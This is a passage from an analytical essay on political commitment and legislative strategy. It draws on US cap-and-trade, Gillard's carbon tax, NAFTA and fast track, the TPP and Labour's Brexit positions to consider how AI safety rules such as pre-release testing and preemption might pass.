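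The cost campaign cannot explain the whole defeat, because public concern about the climate peaked in mid-2007 and fell through 2008, before the House bill existed. Skocpol cites research by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, who attributed the rises and falls in concern mainly to what politicians in each party said and found that the economy and war casualties had modest effects. By the time most people heard the $3,100 figure, many Republicans had already been told by their own side that the problem was exaggerated.

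She also thinks opponents did not need to win over the public, because they had power inside the Republican Party. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009, backed challengers against Republicans who compromised. Mike Castle, a Delaware congressman who had supported cap-and-trade, lost a Senate primary in 2010 to a much weaker candidate. McCain, who also faced a primary challenge that year, stopped supporting climate bills. He had once been at level 4, so sponsoring a bill does not guarantee that a politician will keep supporting it.

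### The No Climate Tax pledge

Americans for Prosperity, founded by the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, also asked politicians to sign a No Climate Tax pledge. According to Tax Policy Center, signers promised to oppose any climate legislation that included "a net increase in government revenue". Inside Climate News' *Tax Pledge Adds Another Political Hurdle to U.S. Climate Action* reported that more than 530 local, state and national officials had signed before the new Congress met in January 2011. Tax Policy Center later counted about 140 House members, 26 senators and eight governors among the signers.

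The pledge works well as a commitment device because anyone can check any bill against it, including future ones. Because it is a pledge to oppose, it only has to name the feature that all the opponents dislike. A pledge to support a climate law would be harder to write because it would have to specify a limit, a date and exemptions, and each detail would put off some signers.

The pledge's text is narrower than its name. The Tax Policy Center points out that a signer could vote for a carbon tax that raised no net revenue, for example one offset by equal cuts to other taxes. Skocpol's yearly checks would be a borderline case, because supporters could call them a tax refund and opponents could call them government spending paid for by a new tax. A signer who wanted to compromise would have to explain this distinction to primary voters who had heard only "no climate tax".

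The pledge probably did more to prevent another attempt than to defeat the 2009 bill. The Tax Policy Center counts 26 senators who signed, including Ted Cruz, who arrived in 2013, and even 26 is 15 short of the 41 needed to block a bill. But according to Skocpol, Republicans who had signed pledges against cap-and-trade filled important House committees from 2011. Bills go to those committees first, so a pledge can matter even if most members haven't signed it.

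### Disputes over the American defeat

Skocpol mainly compares climate reform with health reform, which passed in March 2010 despite fierce opposition. Health reformers had a national network of unions, consumer groups and local organizations that kept pressing wavering Democrats until the final vote, while climate reformers had negotiators and advertisements. She concludes that climate reformers needed a broad movement with a simple proposal that would benefit families.

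Her critics disagreed about how close the bill had come and who was to blame.

- Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, insisted that Democrats had 51 votes and could have used budget rules to avoid a filibuster. Skocpol replied that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out that route.
- Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a member of the coalition, argued that a loss can result from poor execution of a good plan.
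- David Roberts, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, agreed with her that the radicalization of the conservative movement was the main obstacle, but thought that many people besides environmentalists had failed to see it coming.
- Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) pointed out that American bills usually fail, because the system has so many places to stop them.

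The last objection is hard to answer with one success and one failure. Health reform and climate policy differed in many ways besides their campaigns, and Democrats from coal and oil states had a reason to resist a limit on emissions that had no parallel in health care. Skocpol accepts that the 60-vote rule and these regional divisions explain much of the result. A larger movement might have persuaded some Democrats, but it probably could not have persuaded many Republicans who feared primary challenges.

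The 219 House members who voted yes took a risk for a bill that never became law. Democrats lost the House that November, though Skocpol attributes the loss mainly to the slow economic recovery and low turnout among younger and minority voters, and the environment was not a high priority for most voters. Candidates in both parties then said less about climate change, and neither Obama nor his opponent, Mitt Romney, made it a campaign issue in 2012.

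### Australia: a clear promise and its price

In 2007 the leaders of both main Australian parties promised to put a price on carbon emissions. Shortly before the August 2010 election, Labor's new prime minister, Julia Gillard, said, "There will be no carbon tax under the Government I lead."

Gillard had also said that she would treat victory as a mandate for a carbon price if the community was ready for one, and she had not ruled out a trading scheme, according to a newspaper article published on election day in 2010. The host reads from the article in *Transcript of interview with John Stanley, 2UE*, held in PM Transcripts, an official archive of prime ministers' interviews. She had therefore made a clear promise against one instrument and a conditional promise about another that does much the same thing.

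The election left Labor without a majority, and Gillard governed with the support of the Greens and independents. On February 24, 2011, she announced a carbon price that the government would fix for the first few years before a market set it. The next morning a radio host played back her promise and asked whether it was a lie. In PM Transcripts' *Transcript of interview with Neil Mitchell, 3AW* (2011), she dismissed the question as semantic but conceded that a fixed price is "effectively like a tax". The comparison was fair economically, but it was also the one her opponents wanted.

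Labor's support fell at once. The figures below come from the Newspoll reported in The Poll Bludger's *Newspoll* (2011), and the earlier ones are calculated from the changes it gives.

| Newspoll | Before the announcement | Early March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's first-preference vote | 36% | 30% |
| Approval of Gillard | 50% | 39% |
| Support for a carbon price | 47% (November 2010) | 42% |

Gillard's approval fell about twice as far as support for the policy, which suggests that voters were punishing her for more than the policy. The comparison is rough, because the three questions measure different things and a prime minister's rating may fall further after any bad news. A poll by another firm that week found a smaller drop in Labor's vote.

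Essential Report's *Leadership or Broken Promise* (2011) found that 59 percent thought Gillard had broken a promise and should wait until after the next election, while 27 percent thought she was showing strong leadership. Even among Labor voters, 33 percent chose the first answer. But the question began with the opposition's claim of a "backflip", which may have pushed people toward that answer. It also had no option for people who thought she had broken her promise but should go ahead anyway. The Poll Bludger reported that in the same week 47 percent wanted action on climate change as soon as possible, so many Australians probably held something like that view.

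The NZ Herald later reported that satisfaction with Gillard had dropped to 28 percent, 22 points below its level before the announcement. Labor was still suffering when the carbon price took effect in July 2012, with 28 percent of first preferences to the opposition's 46 (Eco-Business, *Gillard's labor loses support after Australia carbon tax enacted*).

By then the promise itself had become a grievance. The Nielsen pollster John Stirton thought voters considered it separately from the tax, according to the host in PM Transcripts' *Transcript of interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM* (2012). In February 2013 Essential Report asked people who thought the economy was good why the government was still unpopular. Seven percent blamed the cost of the carbon tax, down from 17 percent the previous May, while 27 percent said voters did not trust the prime minister. These respondents were probably less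 worried about their bills than other Australians, so the poll may understate anger about the cost. Still, fear of higher prices seems to have faded faster than distrust of the prime minister.

Gillard kept most of her other promises. *And now for a newsflash*, an analysis of 232 of them, calls the gap between that record and her reputation a "pledge puzzle" and suggests that voters weigh promises by how much they matter. The broken-promises experiment with a fictional legislator points the same way, but it could not show how large the effect can be, since his promise concerned a state tax break and he had no opponent repeating it for two and a half years, as Gillard did.

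Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, called Gillard's policy a "great big tax on everything", according to *A Referendum on the Carbon Tax?* (Rootes, 2014). Gillard complained that he had once called a tax the simplest way to price carbon. In an interview from PM Transcripts, a host told her that Abbott had described his promise to repeal the policy as a pledge "written in blood". Abbott's own climate plan was much vaguer. *Missing in action?*, a study of the 2013 campaign, reports that a former leader of his party had called it a "fig leaf" and that the economist Ross Garnaut complained that it lacked detail and costing.

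Abbott won the 2013 election easily, and Parliament repealed the carbon price the following year. He had been at level 3 on repeal but close to level 1 on what would replace the carbon price. Gillard had been at level 3 against a carbon tax, then reached level 5 for a policy she admitted was like one. Her broken promise gave Abbott an accusation that voters could understand without knowing climate policy, but it was only one cause of Labor's defeat. The party was also deeply divided and had replaced her with Kevin Rudd months before the election.

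### What the three cases imply for AI rules

To see where AI resembles these cases, it helps to compare when a specific text appeared in each, what people heard about its costs, and which party they associated with the issue.

| | Britain | United States | Australia | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of a specific text | Before the parties competed | After they had moved apart | After a promise against it | Several rival texts, with no party leader behind most of them |
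| Who pays first | The government has a duty to meet targets | Energy and industrial companies | About 500 companies | A few developers |
| Cost that voters hear about | Little at first | Up to $3,100 a family | Petrol and power prices | Losing to China, losing access to models |
| Party with the issue | Contested | Democrats | Labor and the Greens | Unsettled |

The timing of Britain's climate law depended on a simple text being ready when Cameron, as party leader, wanted a new image. British MPs now have Alex Sobel's bill, which would ban superintelligent AI outright, so a leader who took it up would have to defend a ban. ControlAI's statement is easier to sign but contains no duty that a rival could match or strengthen. A short bill with one enforceable requirement, such as independent tests before release, would be closer to what Cameron adopted. It could also embarrass Labour, whose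 business secretary has now rejected that requirement.

A politician who tried Cameron's approach in the United States would have a harder time. A Republican who wanted to look more serious about AI than President Trump could adopt Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but competition between the parties would produce a law only if enough members of Congress were free to follow. McCain's career shows how primaries can limit that freedom. The evidence on whether they will do so on AI is mixed so far. Leading the Future has money to spend on primaries, but Doug Fiefia won his in Utah after resisting the White House, and Republican voters have no strong tradition of opposing AI rules.

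The Australian case suggests that voters may object even to rules that fall on only a few companies. Gillard stressed that only 500 large polluters would pay and that nine in ten households would get help, but radio hosts asked about petrol. One listener calculated that the price would cost him $463 and he would get $3 in assistance, though Gillard suspected he had left out family payments. Voters saw a tax on companies as a tax on themselves because they expected companies to pass it on.

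AI companies would find it harder to make the same case against testing. The highest fine under New York's RAISE Act is at most 0.6 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Even if a company passed the whole fine on to its customers, they would hardly notice. Most people also need electricity and fuel more than they need the newest AI model. A pause, however, would withhold better products and could hurt pensions and jobs that depend on AI investment. Opponents could put a price per household on a pause much as they did on cap-and-trade, and that figure would be as difficult to disprove.

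Opponents of AI rules already warn that milder rules would bring other harms, chiefly losing to China or losing access to the best models. These warnings are less personal than an electricity bill, so they may frighten voters less, but they also require less evidence. Supporters of AI rules have an advantage that climate campaigners lacked, because power bills, which were used to argue against climate regulation, are a reason to regulate data centers. This helps only with rules about construction.

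A small number of companies can also organize more easily than millions of motorists. Skocpol noticed that companies in the climate coalition could bargain for a favorable bill while their trade associations lobbied against it. The environmental groups were relying entirely on a deal, so they kept making concessions. AI developers can also negotiate rules while funding political opposition. Greg Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI while helping to fund Leading the Future. Safety groups would negotiate from a stronger position if they had a credible alternative to a deal, such as state laws that stay in force if talks fail.

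The American record on issue ownership is discouraging because politicians divided long before their voters did. Between 1990 and 2000 the gap between the parties in Congress more than doubled, while Republican and Democratic voters remained 10 to 15 points apart on environmental spending. Congress could therefore split over AI even if polls show similar worry among both parties' voters. Passing laws may earn a party ownership, as Egan found, but it also gives the other party a target. Democrats passed large climate investments in 2022 without a Republican vote, and the next Republican Congress dismantled them, according to the Center for American Progress's *Climate Deniers of the 119th Congress and the Second Trump Administration*. Those investments gave money away, so high costs to voters cannot explain why Republicans dismantled them.

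A candidate could repeat Gillard's mistake in AI policy, where several instruments can look alike. She might promise "no licensing" and later vote for a law that requires developers to pass a test before release. She could explain the difference, but an opponent could still play the recording of her promise and accuse her of breaking it. She would do better to rule out only the result that voters fear, as Obama did with his tax promise. For example, she could promise that small companies would not need government approval for their products.

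The most attractive feature of the British law, that MPs could agree on a binding target and leave the methods for later, is also the hardest to copy for AI. It worked for emissions because they are measured in tonnes, and an independent committee can report whether the total is falling. Catastrophic AI risk has no such unit, so if a law told ministers to reduce it by 80 percent, nobody could show whether they had succeeded. Parliament could instead fix dates by which ministers must set testing standards, and have a committee report on whether they had done so. But lawmakers would then have to agree on testing as the method from the start, and Friends of the Earth deliberately kept that kind of choice out of its bill.

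## Trade agreements and the customs union question

The British climate law let MPs agree on a target and leave the methods for later. American trade law can similarly let Congress set goals, have the president negotiate an agreement to meet them, and then vote on the finished text. Candidates still have to talk about trade agreements before that vote, usually to supporters who disagree about them. Bill Clinton in 1992, Hillary Clinton in 2015 and the British Labour Party after the Brexit referendum all put off a clear answer, with different results.

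### Bill Clinton's conditions

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most tariffs and quotas among the United States, Canada and Mexico over 15 years. President George H. W. Bush's administration negotiated it, and during the 1992 election Bush pressed Bill Clinton, his Democratic opponent, to say whether he supported it. Many exporters hoped to sell more in Mexico, but unions expected factories to move there because some Mexican firms paid about a tenth of American wages. Ross Perot, the independent candidate, agreed with the unions.

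Clinton avoided the question until October, when he said in Raleigh, North Carolina, that he would sign the treaty "if and only if" the three countries reached three more accords, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Insists on New Accords in Trade Treaty*. One would let the United States raise barriers against unexpected surges of imports. The other two would create commissions to oversee labor and environmental standards.

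Companies and unions could each find a promise in the speech. Clinton said there was no need to reopen the agreement, so companies could expect the text Bush had negotiated. Unions could expect a delay, because Clinton's aides said he would not send Congress a bill until all three accords were ready. Bush wanted Congress to act by early 1993 and add safeguards later if necessary. In *Expanding trade and creating American jobs*, a published extract from the speech, Clinton complains that factories on the Mexican border often broke labor rules, then credits Mexico's reforms with creating American jobs. Bush's spokeswoman accused Clinton of trying to make every audience believe he was on its side.

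He was more specific than that. He backed an existing text, which is level 4 on the commitment scale, and anyone could check whether the three accords existed before he signed. But he set no minimum strength for them and would decide himself whether they were good enough. He also asked voters whom they trusted to protect workers and communities, which turned a positional issue into a valence issue.

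Nobody can say how many votes the speech won. The economy dominated the election, and Clinton won with 43 percent of the vote against two rivals who had clear positions on NAFTA. The speech at least gave unions a reason to keep supporting him without threatening companies with a renegotiation of the main text.

### What the conditions produced

Clinton's negotiators finished the side agreements in August 1993. In Raleigh, Clinton had wanted a labor commission with "resolution powers and remedies", according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions. *NAFTA Labor Side Agreement* (Bolle 2001) reports that the three governments instead agreed to promote 11 labor principles. Each country had to enforce its existing laws but did not have to pass new ones, and the strongest response to a failure to enforce them depended on the principle involved.

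| Labor principles | Strongest response if a country fails to enforce its own law |
|---|---|
| Rights to organize, bargain collectively and strike | Talks between governments |
| Forced labor, overtime pay, discrimination, equal pay, injury compensation, migrant workers | Talks, then a report by outside experts |
| Child labor, minimum wage, workplace safety | Talks, a report, then a fine and loss of trade benefits |

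A complaint could take more than two years to reach the last stage. Human Rights Watch puts the maximum fine at 0.007 percent of the trade in goods between the countries, or $7 million for every $100 billion.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Opens Drive for Free Trade Pact Votes*, the environmental agreement also allowed eventual trade sanctions against a country that failed to enforce its own laws, and the third accord dealt with import surges. Clinton had therefore met his condition on paper. But no penalty protected the three rights that unions depend on most, and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, led the campaign against NAFTA.

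The conditions also took time to negotiate. Clinton stayed out of the public debate for months while his officials worked on them, and even supporters of NAFTA questioned his commitment. He and his aides replied that endorsing the agreement unconditionally would have weakened their negotiating position with Mexico. That is plausible, since a condition that pleases two audiences at home can also provide leverage abroad.

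### The last votes

In *The Strategic Timing of Position Taking in Congress* (1997), Box-Steffensmeier, Arnold and Zorn use the dates on which House members announced their positions on NAFTA to study when politicians commit themselves. They argue that members announce early if constituents, interest groups and party leaders all want the same thing, and wait if they want different things. Waiting gave members more information. It also gave them bargaining power, since the administration was about 30 votes short a week or so before the vote, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *NAFTA FINAL APPROVAL ASSURED IN WAKE OF HOUSE VOTE* (1993).

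- Mexico accepted price-based protection for American sugar, citrus and vegetable growers in a phone call at four in the morning. As many as 10 undecided votes depended on the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Sends NAFTA to Congress After Reaching Deals* (1993).
- Bill Hefner, a North Carolina Democrat, won an assurance of tough enforcement of the textile rules. Floyd Flake, a New York Democrat, announced his support after meeting Clinton and said he hoped his district would get a small-business program (the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Lobbying Wins More Votes for NAFTA Pact* (1993)).
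- Clay Shaw, a Florida Republican, gained a Mexican promise to extradite a man accused of raping a child in California.

The House approved NAFTA on November 17, 1993, by 234 votes to 200. Republicans voted 132 to 43 in favor and Democrats 156 to 102 against (*House Passes NAFTA, 234-200*, Los Angeles Times, 1993). The agreement would have failed if 17 supporters had switched sides. Florida, the main target of the farm deals, cast 13 of its 23 votes in favor, but NAFTA would have passed by 221 to 213 even if all 13 had gone the other way. No single concession decided the result, though the deals together, Clinton's lobbying and a late improvement in the polls probably all mattered.

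When a reporter asked at a White House briefing what the promises had cost, an official said federal spending had not increased. The reporter then asked how much the deals on tomatoes, citrus, sugar and wheat would add to supermarket prices, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project. Import protection is a convenient favor because shoppers pay for it in small amounts and are unlikely to connect the price of orange juice with a vote in Congress.

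The favors also had political consequences. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported two days after the vote that union leaders had promised revenge on members who switched sides, and that some House members were withholding support for Clinton's health care plan to see what he would offer them. Members' votes have also stayed on record since the campaign. Bernie Sanders, Chuck Schumer and Sherrod Brown voted against NAFTA as House members, while Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey voted for it.

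### Fast track step by step

Hefner and Flake could not amend the NAFTA bill to include their requests, because it came to Congress under a procedure called fast track. For most of the twentieth century, trade talks were mainly about tariffs, and from 1934 Congress let presidents cut them within fixed limits. By the 1970s governments were also negotiating over matters such as safety certification, and carrying out these agreements often required changes to American law. Congress did not want presidents to make those changes alone, but other countries had little reason to make their best offer if Congress could rewrite the deal afterwards.

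The Trade Act of 1974 solved this by guaranteeing a vote and banning amendments. *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* (Beth, 2016) explains how the procedure works.

1. Congress passes a law that lists goals for negotiators and expires after a few years.
2. The president's officials negotiate. They must notify Congress and consult its committees along the way.
3. The president signs the agreement. The House and Senate committees responsible for taxes then usually hold a "mock markup", going through a draft bill and voting on changes to recommend. The president may ignore them.
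4. The president sends the final bill to Congress, and party leaders must introduce it even if they oppose it.
5. Committees have 45 days of session to consider the bill. If a committee does nothing, the bill moves to the floor anyway.
6. Each chamber then has 15 days of session to vote. Debate lasts at most 20 hours, nobody may offer an amendment and a simple majority is enough, so senators cannot use a filibuster.

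Committees developed the mock markup through practice, and later trade laws added many of the duties to consult. Congress can also withdraw the procedure that guarantees a trade agreement a vote. In April 2008 George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia before the committees had held a mock markup, and two days later the House voted to remove the guarantee.

The goals in the first step can be very broad. According to Bolle, the 1988 law that governed NAFTA asked negotiators "to promote respect for worker rights", which could cover anything from a joint statement to heavy sanctions, so members of Congress could support it without choosing between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor Enforcement Issues in U.S. FTAs* (2020) describes how later agreements went further, and how Congress asked for labor rules that countries could enforce like their other obligations. Vague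 goals can therefore become binding duties over several rounds, although in this case it took more than a decade.

### Clauses without owners

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argues that voters can hold a member of Congress responsible for an effect on their lives only if they notice it, connect it with a government action and see what their own representative contributed. Arnold calls such an effect traceable. Leaders who want to pass a measure that would burden voters can try to prevent one of these steps.

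Fast track mainly breaks the third link for individual clauses. Suppose a House member thinks the labor sanctions in NAFTA are too weak. On an ordinary bill, a colleague could propose stronger ones and force a recorded vote. Under fast track no such vote takes place, so she can support the agreement and tell unions she would have preferred a stronger labor clause. Another member can tell farmers he would have preferred no labor clause, and nobody can check whether either is sincere.

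R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) explains why members might want this. Weaver argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. They may keep a painful choice off the agenda, pass it to somebody else or tie their own hands. Fast track passes the drafting to the president and ties members' hands on amendments. (Mayhew's credit claiming still has a place in it, since a member can announce the textile or sugar deal she won.)

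Tariffs show how members of Congress can avoid blame by not voting. For years, Congress could truthfully blame presidents for the damage tariffs did. DeLuca (2026) argues in *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power* that members gave up this excuse in September 2026 by approving a Russian sanctions bill that allowed new duties. Congress has a similar excuse on AI while it leaves safety to the White House accord, which no member had to vote for.

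But fast track leaves the final vote fully traceable. In the NAFTA debate, Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, warned colleagues that voters would throw them out at the next election. A yes vote counted as level 5 on the whole agreement, even if the member had no recorded position on any part of it.

Voting for the procedure can become as risky as voting for the agreement itself. In June 2015 the House voted separately on renewing fast track and on aid for workers who lost jobs to trade, and both had to pass. Fast track won by 219 to 211, but aid lost by 302 to 126, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)*. Many Democrats who normally supported the aid voted against it to stop fast track. Six days later the House approved fast track without the aid, by 218 to 206. By then a large agreement was nearly complete, so unions and companies treated the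 vote on the rules as a vote on the agreement.

### Hillary Clinton and the Pacific agreement

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement between the United States and 11 other countries. As secretary of state, Hillary Clinton said in 2012 that it "sets the gold standard in trade agreements". In her 2014 memoir she reserved judgment until she could evaluate the final text. During the 2015 fight over fast track, she said she would "probably not" vote for it and that her main concern was the aid for workers.

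Negotiators finished the TPP on October 5, 2015. Two days later Clinton, then running for president, said she was "not in favor of what I have learned about it". The public did not see the text for another month. Sanders, her main rival for the Democratic nomination, had opposed the agreement throughout, and their first debate was six days away.

Bill Clinton had attached conditions to his support for NAFTA that he could meet himself after winning. Hillary Clinton was waiting for the text of the TPP, which other people were writing, so she lost her reason to wait when they finished. She moved to level 4 opposition, and her earlier praise for the agreement made the change hard to believe. In July 2016 Terry McAuliffe, the governor of Virginia and an old friend of hers, suggested that she would support the TPP after the election if negotiators changed some of it. Her campaign denied this, and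 the next month she promised to oppose it as president.

Donald Trump opposed the TPP too, so voters had no major-party nominee who supported it. President Obama had signed it in February 2016, and fast track would have guaranteed a vote once he submitted a bill. He never submitted one because the agreement lacked the votes to pass. Trump withdrew in January 2017, and the other 11 countries went ahead without the United States. Congress never voted on the TPP, although it had renewed fast track for that purpose and doing so had been politically difficult.

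Trump later used fast track to replace NAFTA with the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement. The authority lapsed in 2021 under Joe Biden, who never used it. In *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, LeClercq (2026), a former trade official, argues that Congress lost its main say over negotiations as a result. Presidents can still make deals that don't need legislation, and members of Congress no longer have a list of goals to measure those deals against.

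### Labour's two Brexit elections

Countries in a customs union charge no tariffs on one another's goods and the same tariffs on goods from other countries. Britain belonged to one as a member of the European Union. After the 2016 referendum, in which 52 percent voted to leave, it had to decide whether to stay in some form of customs union. Staying in one would help manufacturers with suppliers across Europe but would prevent Britain from setting its own tariffs. Labour had many voters on both sides of the referendum.

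Labour's 2017 manifesto accepted the referendum result and emphasized "retaining the benefits" of the customs union and the single market, which removes trade barriers other than tariffs. It also said that free movement of workers would end, though the EU had insisted that the single market required free movement. A voter could reasonably think either that Labour would stay close to the EU or that it would leave almost completely. The position was level 2 because it gave a direction without choosing an arrangement.

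Labour won 40 percent of the vote, nearly ten points more than in 2015, and the Conservatives lost their majority. The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, offers only limited support for the idea that vagueness caused the rise. *Brexit or Corbyn?* (2018), by the survey's researchers Mellon, Evans and colleagues, followed the same voters over several years. It found that views on Brexit explained much of the movement between parties after 2015, but that Labour's surge during the campaign owed more to the improving reputation of its leader, Jeremy Corbyn. Vagueness may have helped by not driving voters away while Corbyn won them over.

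Labour then became more specific in stages. In February 2018 Corbyn called for a new customs union with the EU, a level 3 position, and that autumn the party conference agreed to keep a second referendum as an option. By the December 2019 election Labour was promising to negotiate a new deal within three months and to hold a referendum within six, with a choice between that deal and remaining in the EU. Corbyn said he would stay neutral, so voters knew the timetable but not which outcome Labour wanted.

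Labour's share fell to 32 percent. YouGov's large surveys after each election show how people voted according to their choice in the referendum.

| Labour's share among | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People who had voted to remain | 55% | 49% |
| People who had voted to leave | 24% | 14% |

If Leave and Remain voters were about equal in number, Labour lost roughly five points of the national vote among Leave voters and three among Remain voters. The Conservatives promised to "get Brexit done" and won 74 percent of Leave voters. The Liberal Democrats promised to cancel Brexit if they won a majority, and won about a fifth of Remain voters.

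### Did rising salience make the difference?

*Too Important to Ignore?* (2022) tests whether voters' reaction to ambiguity depends on how much they care about the issue, instead of following the usual view that voters tolerate or dislike ambiguity in general. In March 2021, 1,869 Dutch adults received a budget of credits to spend on votes for or against six policy statements, including one on a referendum about EU membership. Each extra vote on the same statement took more credits than the last, so people had to save their credits for the issues they cared about. They then chose between pairs of invented candidates who agreed with them, disagreed with them or were vague on each issue.

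People who spent no credits on an issue treated a vague candidate almost like one who agreed with them. On the issues people cared about most, she came about halfway between a candidate who agreed and one who disagreed. The results can be turned into a rule for campaigns. Suppose a share *a* of voters agrees with the majority view. A candidate who takes that view pleases *a* and displeases the rest, so she should stay vague as long as *a* is below

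*a\** = (support when vague − support when disagreeing) ÷ (support when agreeing − support when disagreeing).

For example, if 65 percent of voters choose a candidate who agrees with them, 35 percent choose one who disagrees and 51.5 percent choose one who is vague, *a\** is (51.5 − 35) ÷ (65 − 35), or 55 percent. In the experiment, the threshold was roughly that for the most salient issues and about 80 percent for the least salient.

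Assuming equal groups again, about 70 percent of Labour's voters in 2017 supported Remain, which is between the 55 and 80 percent cutoffs. If Labour mainly wanted to keep these voters, then under the rule it should have been vague while Brexit mattered little to them and backed Remain once it mattered a lot. But the whole electorate was split almost evenly, so a party trying to appeal to everybody should have stayed vague in both cases. The experiment led to the same conclusion about a Dutch party and the EU referendum.

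Applying the rule to Britain has several problems.

- Brexit was already highly salient in 2017. More than a third of the British Election Study's respondents named it or the EU as the most important issue, far more than named the health service. Concern rose during the parliamentary deadlock of 2019, but not from a low level.
- Labour's position also changed between the elections, so they do not compare the same vague promise at two levels of salience.
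- Its rivals had become clearer on both sides. Kamala Harris's vague statement on health insurance lost her committed supporters to a clear rival in a similar way.
- Corbyn had become deeply unpopular by 2019, and his popularity had driven much of the rise in 2017.

Brexit's rising salience probably contributed to Labour's losses, but the two election results alone cannot show how much. The British Election Study interviewed the same people repeatedly, which would allow a better test. Among people with similar opinions of Corbyn, researchers could compare those who began to care more about Brexit after 2017 with those who had cared just as much all along. If salience was responsible, Labour should have lost a larger share of the first group.

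Parliament's own attempts to settle the question matter more for lawmaking. On April 1, 2019, MPs voted on several alternatives to the government's Brexit deal. A customs union lost by 276 votes to 273, and a second referendum lost by 292 to 280. Peter Kyle, who later drew up Labour's early plans for AI rules, had helped devise the referendum proposal. Some MPs who wanted a referendum would not also vote for a customs union. They could hold out for their first choice because they were voting on several options rather than choosing between one package and the status quo.

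### A fast track for AI rules

Members of Congress who have voiced concern about AI could use a similar procedure to commit themselves before they agree on specific clauses. Congress would first pass a law setting goals, such as independent testing of the most advanced models and a single national standard for developers. A commission or the president would draft the rules with companies, states and safety groups. Both chambers would then have to vote on the draft by a fixed date, without amendments.

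The ban on amendments could keep a bargain intact. Suppose 40 senators each gain 3 points from a testing rule and the other 60 each lose 1. A different 40 gain 3 from preemption, and everyone else loses 1. Each proposal alone fails 60 to 40. Combined, they give 80 senators a net gain of 2 each and the remaining 20 a net loss of 2 each, so the package passes 80 to 20. If amendments were possible, a majority would want to remove each half. AI companies might also accept stricter tests in exchange for preemption if they knew that Congress could not keep the tests and drop preemption, much as foreign governments wanted assurance about trade.

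The same feature can let a bad bargain pass. If each loss in the example were 2.5 points rather than 1, 80 senators would still gain 0.5 each and the package would pass, but the other 20 would lose 5 each. The total loss would be 100 points, against a total gain of 40. Members can use an amendment to find out whether a clause has enough support to justify the losses it causes.

Voters could also no longer tell who had supported a weak definition of a dangerous model, because no member would have voted on it. Much of the bargaining would move to the drafting stage, where the largest developers have the most staff and information. Members who stayed undecided until late could still demand favors, as they did in 1993, and might ask for a data center or an exemption for a local company. Vague goals would also let the drafters claim success after achieving very little, just as Clinton could accurately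 say that his labor agreement promoted worker rights.

Trade experience suggests three practical problems for supporters of AI rules.

The first vote would be difficult because a law creating the procedure would need 60 votes in the Senate, although the final bill would need only a simple majority. Members could support the goals without endorsing any clause, which should help. But the 2015 votes show that opponents will treat a vote on the procedure as a vote on the policy if they can guess what it will produce.

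A hostile president could also block a fast-track procedure for AI rules. Presidents wanted fast track for trade because it helped them finish agreements, whereas Trump opposes mandatory AI rules. He could veto the bill creating the procedure, or never submit a bill under it, as happened with the TPP. Congress could avoid the second problem by having an independent commission submit the draft directly, but he could still veto the resulting bill.

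Finally, the draft might lose. Between January and March 2019 the House of Commons rejected Theresa May's Brexit agreement three times, by 432 to 202, 391 to 242 and 344 to 286. MPs could not rewrite the agreement without reopening talks with the EU. The deadline and the take-it-or-leave-it vote forced them to take a position, and most opposed it. The 42 senators who have voiced concern about AI might reject a testing bill too. Advocates would then at least have a recorded vote, though a heavy defeat could make the next attempt harder.

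A procedure like this would suit a one-time bargain over testing and state laws better than the technical rules themselves. The countries in NAFTA kept the same agreement for a quarter of a century, but AI developers release new models every few months. If every new threshold needed its own guaranteed vote, Congress would soon go back to leaving the details to an agency.
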